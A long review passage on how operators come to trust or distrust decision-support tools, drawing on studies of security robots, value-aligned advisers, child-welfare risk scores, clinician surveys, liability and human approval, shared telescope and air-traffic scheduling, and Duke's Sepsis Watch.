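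Clark found that apparent bad faith damaged trust more than error did, but in the Air Force project, poor performance usually did the most damage. This may be because the bad faith was more obvious in Clark's study. BRIAN stole everything, while Alarcon's participants had to remember what the colours of the boxes meant or work out that the runner had kept money back. Alarcon suspected that some online participants had forgotten what the colours meant, and added a reminder to later experiments. Operators would probably find it at least as hard to recognise selfish advice from a real tool, because bad advice usually looks the same whatever the reason for it.

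### Robots that state their intentions

Designers can also tell people what a machine is for. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), by Lyons and colleagues, tested whether such statements affect trust, using a video of a robot guarding a secure area. The robot checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. Each of the 320 participants took part in one of eight versions of the experiment, which combined different levels of reliability with different statements of the robot's social intent. Reliability and stated intent both affected how trustworthy participants thought the robot was. Reliability also affected their trust in it.

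In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) recruited 340 people online and varied an armed robot's stated intent and how much authority it had to make decisions. People trusted the robot more when its stated intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act on it. Stated good intentions may therefore matter less for a decision-support tool, because an operator can reject its advice.

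These participants were members of the public judging a robot from a distance, with nothing at stake. The questions may also have encouraged them to think of the robot as a person. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) used a similar video in which the robot aimed a bright strobe light at a man who seemed confused about why it had refused him entry. They asked 200 viewers how much they agreed that "the robot is very concerned about others' welfare". Viewers who think robots can't be concerned about anything could disagree, or they could answer as if the question were about the robot's designers, and the rating doesn't show which they did.

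### Why apparent good will can mislead

The main objection to measuring a machine's benevolence is that machines have no intentions. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne make a version of this argument in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier. They argue that trusting someone means relying on their competence and on their willingness to look after what one cares about. A person can betray that trust, but an object can only disappoint. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a tool is benevolent, and an operator who thinks it is has misunderstood what the tool is.

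Mistakenly attributing motives to a tool still affects what people do. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research in which users attributed motives and intentions to language models, the software behind chatbots. The danger is that designers can make a tool seem kinder without improving its advice. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), many studies have found that humanlike names, faces and ways of speaking make AI systems seem more competent, benevolent and honest, and so increase trust. The paper also argues that people who trust a system more see less risk in using it. An operator might then check a friendlier tool less often, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

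Newer evidence links seeing an assistant as humanlike with seeing it as benevolent in particular. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) asked users about an AI assistant built into an online platform. Users who thought it more intelligent also rated it higher on all three grounds for trust: ability (a coefficient of 0.65), integrity (0.49) and benevolence (0.36). With perceived intelligence controlled for, users who saw the assistant as more like a person still tended to think it had their interests in mind. This is a correlation, so feeling well looked after may instead lead people to see the assistant as a person. It also doesn't show that the assistant deserved the trust.

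### Judging the people behind the tool

One answer to the objection is that operators who talk about a tool's good will are judging the people behind it. In Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's example, a parachutist relies on the parachute but trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. Clark makes a similar point about AI. A programmer may have bad intentions, and a hacker may turn a well-meant system against its users, so an operator can reasonably suspect ill will without imagining that the software has feelings.

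Operators can therefore investigate benevolence by asking who paid for a tool, what its designers tried to avoid and who sees the data it collects, none of which they can learn from a friendly voice.

What users say supports this account only in part. According to Alarcon, a 2016 study by Lyons and colleagues showed that perceiving Auto-GCAS as benevolent significantly influenced pilots' trust in it. But benevolence was not among the factors Lyons and colleagues identified in their earlier interviews with test pilots, who cared most about avoiding false alarms. The two findings may be compatible. The engineers had tried above all not to harm or hinder pilots, and pilots would have noticed this mainly because there were few false alarms. They could therefore have inferred the engineers' intentions from the system's behavior and rated its benevolence highly when a questionnaire asked about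 it.

Other pilots assigned responsibility differently. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* draws on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about working with autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as parents to a machine that was still developing, so they would feel responsible if it acted unethically and might not trust it less. Once they felt it had matured, the same behaviour would probably lower their trust. They would then want to understand how it reached its decision and would expect it to show that it was improving.

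These pilots held themselves responsible while the machine was learning and expected to hold the machine, not its designers, responsible later. However, they were talking about an imagined teammate, and people may react less strongly to a real one. In an experiment described in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, people's trust in an AI teammate fell when it behaved unethically but had returned to its original level by the third mission. Trust was not significantly related to how well people performed.

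The idea that operators judge people through their tools is therefore more useful as advice than as a description of what operators do. Researchers could test it by giving operators identical software and varying only what they are told about who ordered it and why. If operators' ratings of the tool's benevolence changed, that would be good evidence that they were judging the people who ordered it. Varying only the software's tone of voice would show how much tone alone could change the ratings.

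### Suspicion of hidden purposes

Operators may also suspect that a tool has a purpose nobody has told them about. Some users of the TREWS sepsis alert, for example, worried that regulators would use such tools to dictate treatment. More accurate predictions would not have removed this worry, because it was about what regulators might do with the tools.

Many decision-support tools could also be used to monitor staff. TREWS recorded responses to its alerts, so its developers knew how quickly clinicians answered them. A manager could also use the nursing records behind CONCERN's scores to compare nurses. There is no evidence that either hospital system monitored staff this way, but suspicion alone could change how they work. Some nurses already adjusted their notes to influence CONCERN's score. If nurses who suspected monitoring also wrote notes to look busy, the scores would become less accurate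 and the tool less trustworthy.

Unlike doubt about a tool's competence, fear of losing one's job can grow when the tool performs well. A hospital might try to build trust in monitoring software by publicising a trial that showed it could monitor patients as well as nurses do. That result would reassure a nurse who doubted the software's accuracy, but would alarm one who expected the hospital to cut staff.

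A tool adopted to save money can still be good for its users. The US Air Force was working on an early version of Auto-GCAS in the mid-1980s, but it didn't start installing the system on much of its fighter fleet until about 30 years later. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the prospect of saving money by reducing accidents finally persuaded the Pentagon. Pilots came to trust the system anyway. The Air Force could save this money only by preventing crashes, which also kept pilots alive. By contrast, a hospital that bought an alert so that it could employ fewer nurses would save on wages even if the alert did nothing for patients or the remaining staff.

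Suspicion can therefore be justified, and an operator who sees an employer's real purpose has better-calibrated trust than one who doesn't. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne criticise organisations that build trust mainly to increase efficiency, because such organisations treat distrust as an obstacle and leave users little freedom to withhold trust. They propose asking users which parts of a system they trust, including the people and institutions behind it. This could reveal, for example, that a nurse trusts an alert's predictions but not the managers who receive its log.

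An operator who distrusts the people behind a tool may still use it just as much, or more. A nurse who thinks managers read the alert log may answer every alert immediately, and request tests that seem unnecessary, to avoid blame. A hospital that judged trust by response times would mistake this nurse's fear of blame for trust in the alerts.

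## Goal alignment and the decisions operators keep

Goal alignment is the match between the goal a tool's advice serves and the operator's own goal. An operator can believe that a tool is accurate and that the people behind it mean well, and still reject its advice because the advice serves the wrong goal. Operators can easily mistake poor alignment for poor accuracy, because they may see an unwelcome plan without the reason for it.

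Suppose a tool must choose between two telescope schedules for the coming night. Schedule A is good for watching a threatened satellite but poor for routine cataloguing. Schedule B is mediocre for the satellite but excellent for cataloguing. The operator cares four times as much about the satellite as about cataloguing, but the tool weights them equally.

| | Watching the satellite | Cataloguing | Total with the operator's weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Total with the tool's weights (0.5 and 0.5) |
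|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Schedule B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

For the operator, schedule A is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76, and schedule B is worth 0.50. The tool proposes B because, with equal weights, B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.55. All four of the tool's scores may be accurate. But an operator who sees only schedule B could reasonably conclude that the tool is bad at watching satellites, and might stop trusting it even for cataloguing. If the tool displayed the separate scores, the operator could see that the problem was the weights and change them.

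Different weights don't always lead to different choices. Schedule A is better for anyone who gives the satellite a weight above about 0.58, so a tool with a weight of 0.6 would agree with this operator. An operator with a weight of 0.6 would prefer A by only 0.62 to 0.60 and would lose little by accepting B. Operators could therefore use a misaligned tool for months and not notice until a night when the two aims seriously conflict.

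### Software that learns a person's priorities

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people trust an adviser more when it adopts the weight they give to each goal. In two experiments with 54 University of Michigan students in total, each participant guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, looking for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported how likely it was that a gunman was inside, and software recommended whether to use an armoured robot for protection. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds. Going in without it meant losing five points of health if a gunman was there. Participants had to save both health and time, and decided for themselves how much each mattered.

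Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the software. One version assumed that the participant's weights matched its own. Another estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict the participant's trust and behaviour, but still based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted the participant's weights as its own.

The software estimated these weights from the participant's choices. For example, someone who uses the armoured robot at a site that is probably empty probably cares more about health than time. But people may also follow advice just because they trust the adviser, so the software assumed that participants follow advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise tend to choose what seems best to them.

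Under this assumption, a refusal gives the software much more information about an operator's aims than an acceptance does. Suppose the software estimates a participant's trust at 0.8 and recommends using the robot. Without advice, a cautious person would use it 90 per cent of the time and a hurried person 20 per cent. With the advice, the cautious person will use it 98 per cent of the time and the hurried person 84 per cent, so an acceptance hardly helps to tell them apart. But the hurried person is eight times as likely to refuse, at 16 per cent against 2 per cent.

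In the first experiment, the software started with a good estimate of people's weights, based on earlier participants. In the second, it started with no information about those weights.

| | Kept its own weights | Learned the person's weights but kept its own aims | Adopted the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 students)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
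| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the software began with a good estimate, adopting each person's weights did not increase trust, presumably because there was little left to correct. Participants were less willing to rely on the version that adapted than on the version that did not learn (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and colleagues suggest that small adjustments may have made the adaptive version seem less predictable. When the software began with no information, adapting increased trust by about half and reduced participants' workload.

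Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the researchers scored it using participants' own stated weights. The researchers, who also report the second experiment in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), think this is because the drone usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves. If so, the adapted advice mostly matched what people were going to do anyway, and they trusted it more because it agreed with them. They also believed they were performing better. A tool that adapts to its operator could therefore improve no decisions and still pass the test of agreement that clinicians applied to CONCERN. However, the second experiment had only 24 participants, and their scores varied widely, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

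In a study described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot that misjudged its partner's attitude to risk made the team perform worse, both in simulations and with real people. The robot seems to have acted alongside its partner instead of just advising, so the partner couldn't protect the team by ignoring it.

Simulations by Bhat and colleagues suggest that alignment matters more when the danger is greater. Misaligned weights greatly reduced simulated people's trust when 70 per cent of sites contained a threat, but had much less effect when 30 per cent did. Even with matching weights, trust was low when the simulated person and the software were both extremely cautious and threats were rare, because the person judged each recommendation by its result and the armoured robot kept going into empty buildings. These results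 follow from the rules the researchers gave the simulated people, but real operators may also judge a sensible precaution harshly when nothing happens.

It is also unclear whose weights a tool should adopt. Bhat and colleagues point out that one person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task. In medical triage, there is often no single right answer. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) lists risk aversion among the attributes that affect trust, drawing on earlier research and interviews with triage experts. If a triage tool adapted to each doctor's attitude to risk, doctors might trust it more, but its advice for the same patient could vary depending on which doctor was using it.

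### Child-welfare tools and the question workers ask

In the field, a tool's aim often depends on what its developers chose to have it predict. Since 2016, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years because of serious safety problems. It shows the result as a score from 1 to 20.

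The staff instead have to decide whether the current report means that someone should visit the family. Researchers observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors in the county. One supervisor said that a family's history of crime or public assistance could produce a high score even if the child in the report was not in danger. The model had stopped using public assistance records in 2018, but the supervisor was right that a family's past could influence the score. Screeners had also seen scores rise when parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes another worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with what was happening now.

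The scores in these cases may still have predicted removal accurately. Families with long records may be more likely to have a child removed within two years, whether or not the current report is serious. A more accurate model of the same outcome would not have satisfied these workers.

A prediction of risk also doesn't measure how much an investigation would help. Suppose one child is at high risk but already sees a social worker every week, while another is at moderate risk and has never had a visit. The tool would rank the first child higher, but a visit might help the second child more. This matters because agencies can't investigate every report. Child-welfare workers are often frustrated that algorithms don't account for the shortage of resources, according to *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021).

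A tool can still help workers whose goal differs from the one it was built for. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. The tool showed them a score for some families, chosen at random, and hid it for the others. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicted removal from home within two years. It did not take into account the allegation the team was discussing.

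The teams knew what the tool predicted and what kind of information it used. Before the trial, workers had also practised on examples where the score should not decide the matter. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and so probably has a low score. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse.

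Teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. With access to the tool, teams chose to investigate more of the children who were at risk of harm, but they did not carry out more investigations overall or of children with high scores. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on several kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

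Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool helped because the score summarised the family's history, so teams could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the workers did with its help. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide was not legally or practically possible.

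The trial did not measure trust, but it shows that a tool can be useful even when its goal differs from its operators' goal. Knowing how the goals differed probably helped the Colorado workers. Allegheny County deliberately told its staff little about the model because it feared they would manipulate the scores, so staff had to guess why a score was high. An operator who knows that a score predicts removal can use it as a summary of the past, but one who thinks it measures present danger will either follow it too closely or decide it is wrong.

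### Setting priorities and approving schedules

In the telescope example, the operator could solve the problem by setting the weights. One of MACHINA's interviewees wanted to do something similar, saying "I want to articulate to the automation what is important." Fitzgerald and colleagues report that interviewees would not trust MACHINA to set priorities, because people are likely to have information about political events and changes in a commander's intent that the software lacks. A diplomatic crisis, for example, could make one satellite much more important overnight without changing anything the telescopes observe. A schedule based on the previous day's priorities would then be wrong, even if the software had calculated it correctly.

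Another interviewee wanted a person to give final approval before MACHINA carried out a schedule, so that operators could adjust it using information from outside the system. Setting priorities gives operators more control than final approval does, because it directs the whole search for a schedule towards the right aim. If operators only approve the result, they see one schedule out of a vast number of possibilities. The operator in the example might reject schedule B without ever learning that schedule A existed. Approval is most useful for catching what the priorities did not cover, such as news that arrived after the software had finished.

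Fitzgerald and colleagues treat these requests as evidence for task assignment, their factor for work that people want to keep for cultural or ethical reasons. But the reason they report for the requests is that people know things the software doesn't. Developers could reduce this limit on the software's ability by giving operators a quick way to enter what they know. An objection based on authority would be harder to remove, because an officer who has to answer for leaving an ally's satellite unwatched would still be responsible for that choice if the software were better informed.

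The published remarks don't show which objection mattered more to the interviewees. Researchers could find out by asking operators whether they would let MACHINA set priorities if it knew everything they knew. Operators who said yes would be worried about what the software doesn't know, and might drop their objection as it improved. Those who said no would probably want to keep the decision whatever the software could do.

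### Trust when patients are sicker

Clinicians also seem less willing to trust a tool when more is at stake. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, completed between February and April 2025. Most worked in intensive care or emergency medicine. The clinicians said whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

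| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI recommendations |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| In the emergency department, with no clear diagnosis yet | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

Trust was significantly higher for stable patients than for each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The survey therefore shows one large drop in trust once a patient is no longer stable, rather than a steady decline as patients get sicker. Strong distrust rose from 2 per cent for stable patients to 12 per cent for those in intensive care.

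Responsibility for a worse outcome could explain the drop, and some of the 11 clinicians interviewed talked about control. A nurse practitioner said that people should be able to override a supportive tool, and an emergency physician said that the plan of care was still up to the human. But the clinicians may also have thought that AI is less accurate for unstable patients, whose condition changes quickly. The survey questions could not separate these explanations.

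Stable ward patients were also outside most respondents' own area of work. Only five of the 57 worked on a general ward or in another setting outside intensive care and emergency medicine. People may trust a tool more in someone else's area because they know less about what can go wrong there. A survey of ward nurses and doctors could test this. If they also trusted AI most for stable ward patients, unfamiliarity would be a less likely explanation.

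In the interviews, clinicians' answers about one case partly contradicted the survey. Darla and colleagues asked three doctors and two other clinicians about five decisions in the treatment of a man with septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection. They were sceptical of AI advice on simple steps that follow a protocol, such as giving the first fluids. They were more open to advice on complicated decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise his blood pressure, though often only if they trusted the underlying data.

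The two results may be compatible because the survey varied how sick the patient was, while the case varied how difficult the decision was for the same very sick patient. Clinicians may want advice when they are unsure what to do and want to keep control when a mistake could kill someone. A hospital that introduced AI only for easy decisions would then offer help where clinicians felt they needed it least. Five people are too few to establish this, though, and the researchers themselves judged how receptive each answer was.

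All of these answers concerned imaginary patients and mock alerts, and 61 per cent of the survey's respondents had never used AI in their clinical work. Several of the researchers were involved in a trial of an AI tool that recommends fluids for patients with infections. The survey is better evidence of where clinicians expect to be cautious than of how they would respond to a real recommendation.

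### Who answers for a wrong decision

Operators who keep the final decision usually also take the blame for errors. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight institutions in Amman, Irbid and Zarqa between November 2025 and February 2026. None of them knew of any Jordanian law on who was liable when AI contributed to a patient's harm.

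Interviewees could imagine being blamed whether they followed a tool or not. A psychiatrist thought a doctor who followed bad advice would probably be liable as the clinician in charge, but did not know whether the hospital or the software company would share the liability. A cardiologist described the opposite case, where a doctor overrides the tool and the patient does badly. People would ask why the doctor had ignored the tool if it turned out to have been right, and the doctor would still be responsible for the decision if it had been wrong.

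Fear of blame can therefore lead to too much reliance or too little, depending on which choice is easier to defend. Many of the Jordanian interviewees said that without clear rules they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. A hospital that asked doctors to justify every override, but not agreement, might push them to rely on the AI too much. In neither case would the doctors' behaviour show how much they trusted the tool.

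Several interviewees proposed dividing responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians, with legal protection for clinicians who act in good faith on the advice of a validated tool. This would reduce the pressure to ignore good advice. It could also weaken the incentive to check the advice, because clinicians who followed the tool would be safe from blame even when it was wrong. Protecting clinicians only if they had examined the patient and recorded their findings would keep more of that incentive.

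Interviewees also cared about how much of the decision the tool made. One was comfortable with AI that flagged an abnormal heart trace but not with AI that recommended a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." A pharmacist similarly welcomed software that identified possible drug interactions but insisted that a pharmacist should decide whether to stop one of the drugs, change the dose or accept the risk. That decision depends on the patient's priorities, which may not be in the record, just as a telescope schedule may depend on a commander's intent.

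Some interviewees had used AI or similar software, while others talked about tools they expected to see in future. Abu Assab and colleagues therefore present the interviews as evidence of perceptions, not of routine use. Clinicians may worry less about liability after using a tool for a year without a dispute, or more after the first lawsuit.

### When human approval is a real check

Operators who can reject a tool's advice may still fail to do so, as when US soldiers did not veto the Patriot system's automatic engagements in 2003. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps a system's output provides no meaningful oversight. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing", which may seem to require only that a person take part, but the paper argues that the EU's AI Act goes further and requires oversight to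 be effective.

An operator's approval rate doesn't show whether they are checking the tool's advice. Suppose an operator approves 98 of 100 schedules. If two schedules were bad and the operator rejected both, they caught every bad schedule. If ten were bad, they approved at least eight bad ones. To tell the difference, someone has to examine a sample of the approved schedules or secretly include some known to be bad.

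Experiments and field studies have produced different results on whether people correct a tool's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people read the files of defendants awaiting trial and made decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it increased racial disparities, because people stayed close to the number they saw.

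Child-welfare workers did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff in Allegheny County were often able to recognise and override erroneous scores from the tool. GroupLens reports that workers' decisions also produced smaller racial disparities than following the scores alone would have. But Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home, so the workers and the tool seem to have corrected some of each other's errors.

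One likely reason for the difference is that the child-welfare workers had their own evidence. They knew what the caller had alleged, and sometimes that a relative with a long record was in prison and had no contact with the child. People in the Green and Chen experiment had only a case file and a number. An operator whose only information comes from the tool can check whether its advice is consistent, but has little basis for judging it wrong. MACHINA's operators would be well placed to notice that a schedule ignored a political crisis, but not that the software had missed a better schedule.

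Approval also requires time. An operator who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that approval turns into rubber-stamping when people have to get through too many cases, and lists several remedies:

- Ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the tool's advice.
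- Show a range instead of a single figure.
- Require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.
- Limit the workload so that people have time to think.
- Check a sample of the cases in which the operator agreed with the tool.

Asking operators for reasons whether they accept or reject a tool's advice matters because agreeing is easier if only rejection requires a reason. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to go through an override process to close a case with a score of 18 or more, but not to follow the score. Written reasons don't guarantee careful thought, however, since a tired operator can type the same sentence repeatedly. Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the tool's advice is harder to evade because they have no advice to copy, but it gives up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

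*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) warns that human review can slow down urgent decisions, such as those in medical emergencies. In such cases, a person who watches the system and can step in may provide better oversight than one who has to approve every action, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* also argues. Organisations can combine the two by requiring approval only for the most important decisions. For example, MACHINA could carry out routine cataloguing under an operator's supervision and request approval only when a schedule would leave a critical satellite unwatched. Operators would still set the priorities, because they would have to decide which satellites were critical.

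Approval is a formality if the person giving it cannot refuse, even if they have enough time and information. An intensive care nurse in the Jordanian study said it would be hard to tell a doctor that an order based on AI advice was wrong, because nurses "carry risk but not authority". If a hospital required such a nurse to confirm each order, it would have a record of a human checking the advice, but the nurse would only be sharing the blame for someone else's decision.

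## Coordination between sites and teams

People who share a decision-support tool from different sites may not know what their colleagues have asked it to do or why their own requests failed. Telescope operators, for example, know little about what other sites need to observe. By contrast, a nurse who doubts a doctor's order knows who gave it and can see the patient.

The evidence that operators want help with scheduling across sites is thin. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the need for it to one interviewee. They later write that "interviewees" described it, but don't identify any others. In the remark they quote, the interviewee imagines a future version of MACHINA in which an operator in Maui could see what an operator in Colorado was scheduling, and the two could perhaps message each other. Many operators did ask for a related feature, a display of where each telescope was, what tasks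 it had and whether it was observing at that moment.

The researchers add that MACHINA should settle competing requests by their priority and the chances of observing each target later. They don't quote an operator who asked for this. These are all proposals, and nobody has reported whether they changed anyone's trust.

### How a shared schedule could help

A shared schedule would give each site facts it lacks, such as which requests are competing for a telescope and which one the software chose. The National Academies describe common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need when their actions depend on each other. The facts in the schedule become common ground only when operators also know that their colleagues have them. If Maui's operator can see that Colorado has one chance to observe a satellite tonight, and Colorado's operator knows that Maui can see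 this, neither has to phone the other about it. Operators can use messages for what the schedule leaves out, such as why a satellite matters.

Common ground would make refusals easier to understand. Suppose both sites want the same telescope at 10 pm. Maui's request has a priority of 8 out of 10, and Colorado's has a 6. Maui's satellite will be in view again at midnight, when the telescope is free and there is a 90 per cent chance of clear sky. Colorado's satellite will not be in view again that night.

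| Who gets the 10 pm slot | What could be lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maui | Colorado's observation, for certain | 6 |
| Colorado | Maui's observation, if it is cloudy at midnight | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |

The software should give the slot to Colorado, even though Maui's request has higher priority. An operator in Maui who sees only Maui's requests will see an important one rejected for no apparent reason, and may conclude that the software ignores priorities. With the shared schedule, the operator can also see Colorado's request, its single opportunity, and the forecast for midnight.

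The operator needs to see the schedule to tell a good refusal from a bad one. Seeing it may lower trust in the software as well as raise it. If the schedule showed that Colorado's satellite would also be in view at 1 am, Maui's operator would have good reason to question the software's decision.

### When one site pays for another's priority

An operator who understands why the software refused a request still loses the observation. If cloud arrives at midnight, Maui misses a satellite that its operator considered more important than Colorado's. The software's decision was good for the network, but Maui's operator may have to explain the gap to a commander.

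The National Academies warn that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have. A shared schedule can reduce this distrust, but it can't remove a real conflict between what is good for one site and what is good for all of them. The National Academies distinguish coordination, which concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, in which people give up some individual benefit for the team. Maui's operator needs the schedule to coordinate with Colorado, but also needs a reason to cooperate, which might be a record showing that Colorado has given up slots for Maui on other nights.

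Automatic decisions may also remove a chance for the sites to build trust in each other. People tend to trust a teammate more after that teammate has given something up to help them. If Maui's operator gave up the slot after a message from Colorado, Colorado would know who had helped, but it might never learn that anyone had lost anything if the software reassigned the slot.

Settling requests by priority works only if a priority of 8 means the same thing at both sites. Operators want to set priorities themselves, but once they know that higher numbers take precedence, each site has a reason to raise its own. The software would then favour whichever site exaggerated more. A shared schedule would make this easier to notice, but someone with authority over both sites would still have to decide what deserves an 8.

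### Tools shared between air traffic facilities

Air traffic controllers have used software that recommends holding flights at one site to reduce congestion at another. In November 2004, traffic coordinators at the Boston, Cleveland, New York and Washington control centres tested the Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor on live flights to Philadelphia. The software recommended takeoff times for aircraft up to 450 miles away, so that they wouldn't all arrive at once and have to circle.

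*The Design of Distributed Scheduling System for Multi-Center Time-Based Metering* describes software that uses a network of local schedulers instead of a single master schedule. Each scheduler resolves conflicts over a short distance and passes constraints on to others, which spreads the delay across a large area. Crowded airspace near Philadelphia can therefore keep an aircraft on the ground in another centre's area, where the coordinator may see no congestion.

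The system as a whole benefited. *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* (Farley, Landry and colleagues, 2005) reports that aircraft spent significantly less time delayed in the air, while total delay from gate to gate did not increase. Tests of the distributed scheduler found 20 to 42 per cent less airborne delay. However, the field test compared only a few days in one month, so differences in weather or traffic could have affected the results. Delay may also have increased at some departure airports even though the total did not.

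Farley and colleagues concluded that the shared information would help coordinators at several facilities find better solutions together. They didn't measure trust, so we can't tell from the test whether a coordinator in Boston accepted a delay because the display made the reason clear or because the procedure required it. They included both management and union representatives from the facilities, so the people who would bear the delays had some part in the evaluation.

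A later system at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina linked controllers with an airline. In September 2017, NASA began a three-year demonstration there of Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2), software for managing aircraft between the gate, the runway and the airspace above. The project's manager wanted everyone involved, including the control tower and the American Airlines staff who direct aircraft near the gates, "seeing the same picture".

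Researchers surveyed four groups of users: the airline's ramp controllers and ramp managers, and the traffic coordinators in the tower and in the approach control facility. *Impact of ATD-2 tools on human factor metrics* reports that the surveys took place after "banks", the busy periods when an airline's flights arrive or leave close together. *Impact of Data Exchange Provided by ATD2 Tools at Charlotte-Douglas International Airport* reports that by the second round of surveys, awareness of the situation had improved in the tower and among ramp controllers, while workload had not changed. This supports the first step of the argument for a shared schedule, because people in different organisations understood more without working harder. It does not show whether they also trusted the software's choices more.

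Some flights from Charlotte need a departure time that fits into traffic farther along the route. Traditionally, a traffic manager at the airport telephoned a manager at the control centre to agree on one. ATD-2 let them do this electronically, and *Evolution of Electronic Approval Request Procedures at Charlotte Douglas International Airport* reports that they did so for more than half of eligible flights during the initial deployment.

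That is substantial reliance on a new tool, and when managers agreed on a time in some other way, they didn't necessarily distrust it. They may have been used to telephoning, or the flight may have needed a conversation, since a phone call lets one manager explain why a time won't work. An electronic request is quicker when there is nothing to explain.

### The nurses and doctors of Sepsis Watch

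At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, one team monitors a tool called Sepsis Watch and another treats the patients. The tool predicts whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Its developers trained the model on 42,000 hospital stays, and it updates its predictions every hour. An application shows each patient as a coloured card, which is black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis and red, orange or yellow for those at high, medium or low risk.

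Nurses from the rapid response team monitor the cards from elsewhere in the hospital. When a card is black or red, a nurse reads the patient's records and calls the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025). That could mean about 20 calls a day to a busy department.

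For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019. The interviews began four months after the system went into use and lasted 35 minutes on average.

The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did. They thought it was more accurate than the warning score they had used before, and their trust grew as they saw it identify patients with sepsis. The doctors said it missed important cases and raised false alarms, although some thought it had made the department more alert to sepsis.

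The nurses and doctors had seen different evidence. One nurse had noticed that patients who came to the nurse's unit from the emergency department had often appeared on Sepsis Watch earlier. A doctor remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. The project team had also given the nurses figures on the programme's success. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught. Without that feedback, doctors would remember the unnecessary calls and have little chance to learn about the useful ones.

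A nurse could also learn something from a warning that the doctor already knew. One doctor complained that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection, reliably led to a call an hour later. The doctor had ordered them because infection was already a possibility, but the nurse hadn't been there and didn't know that until the warning came.

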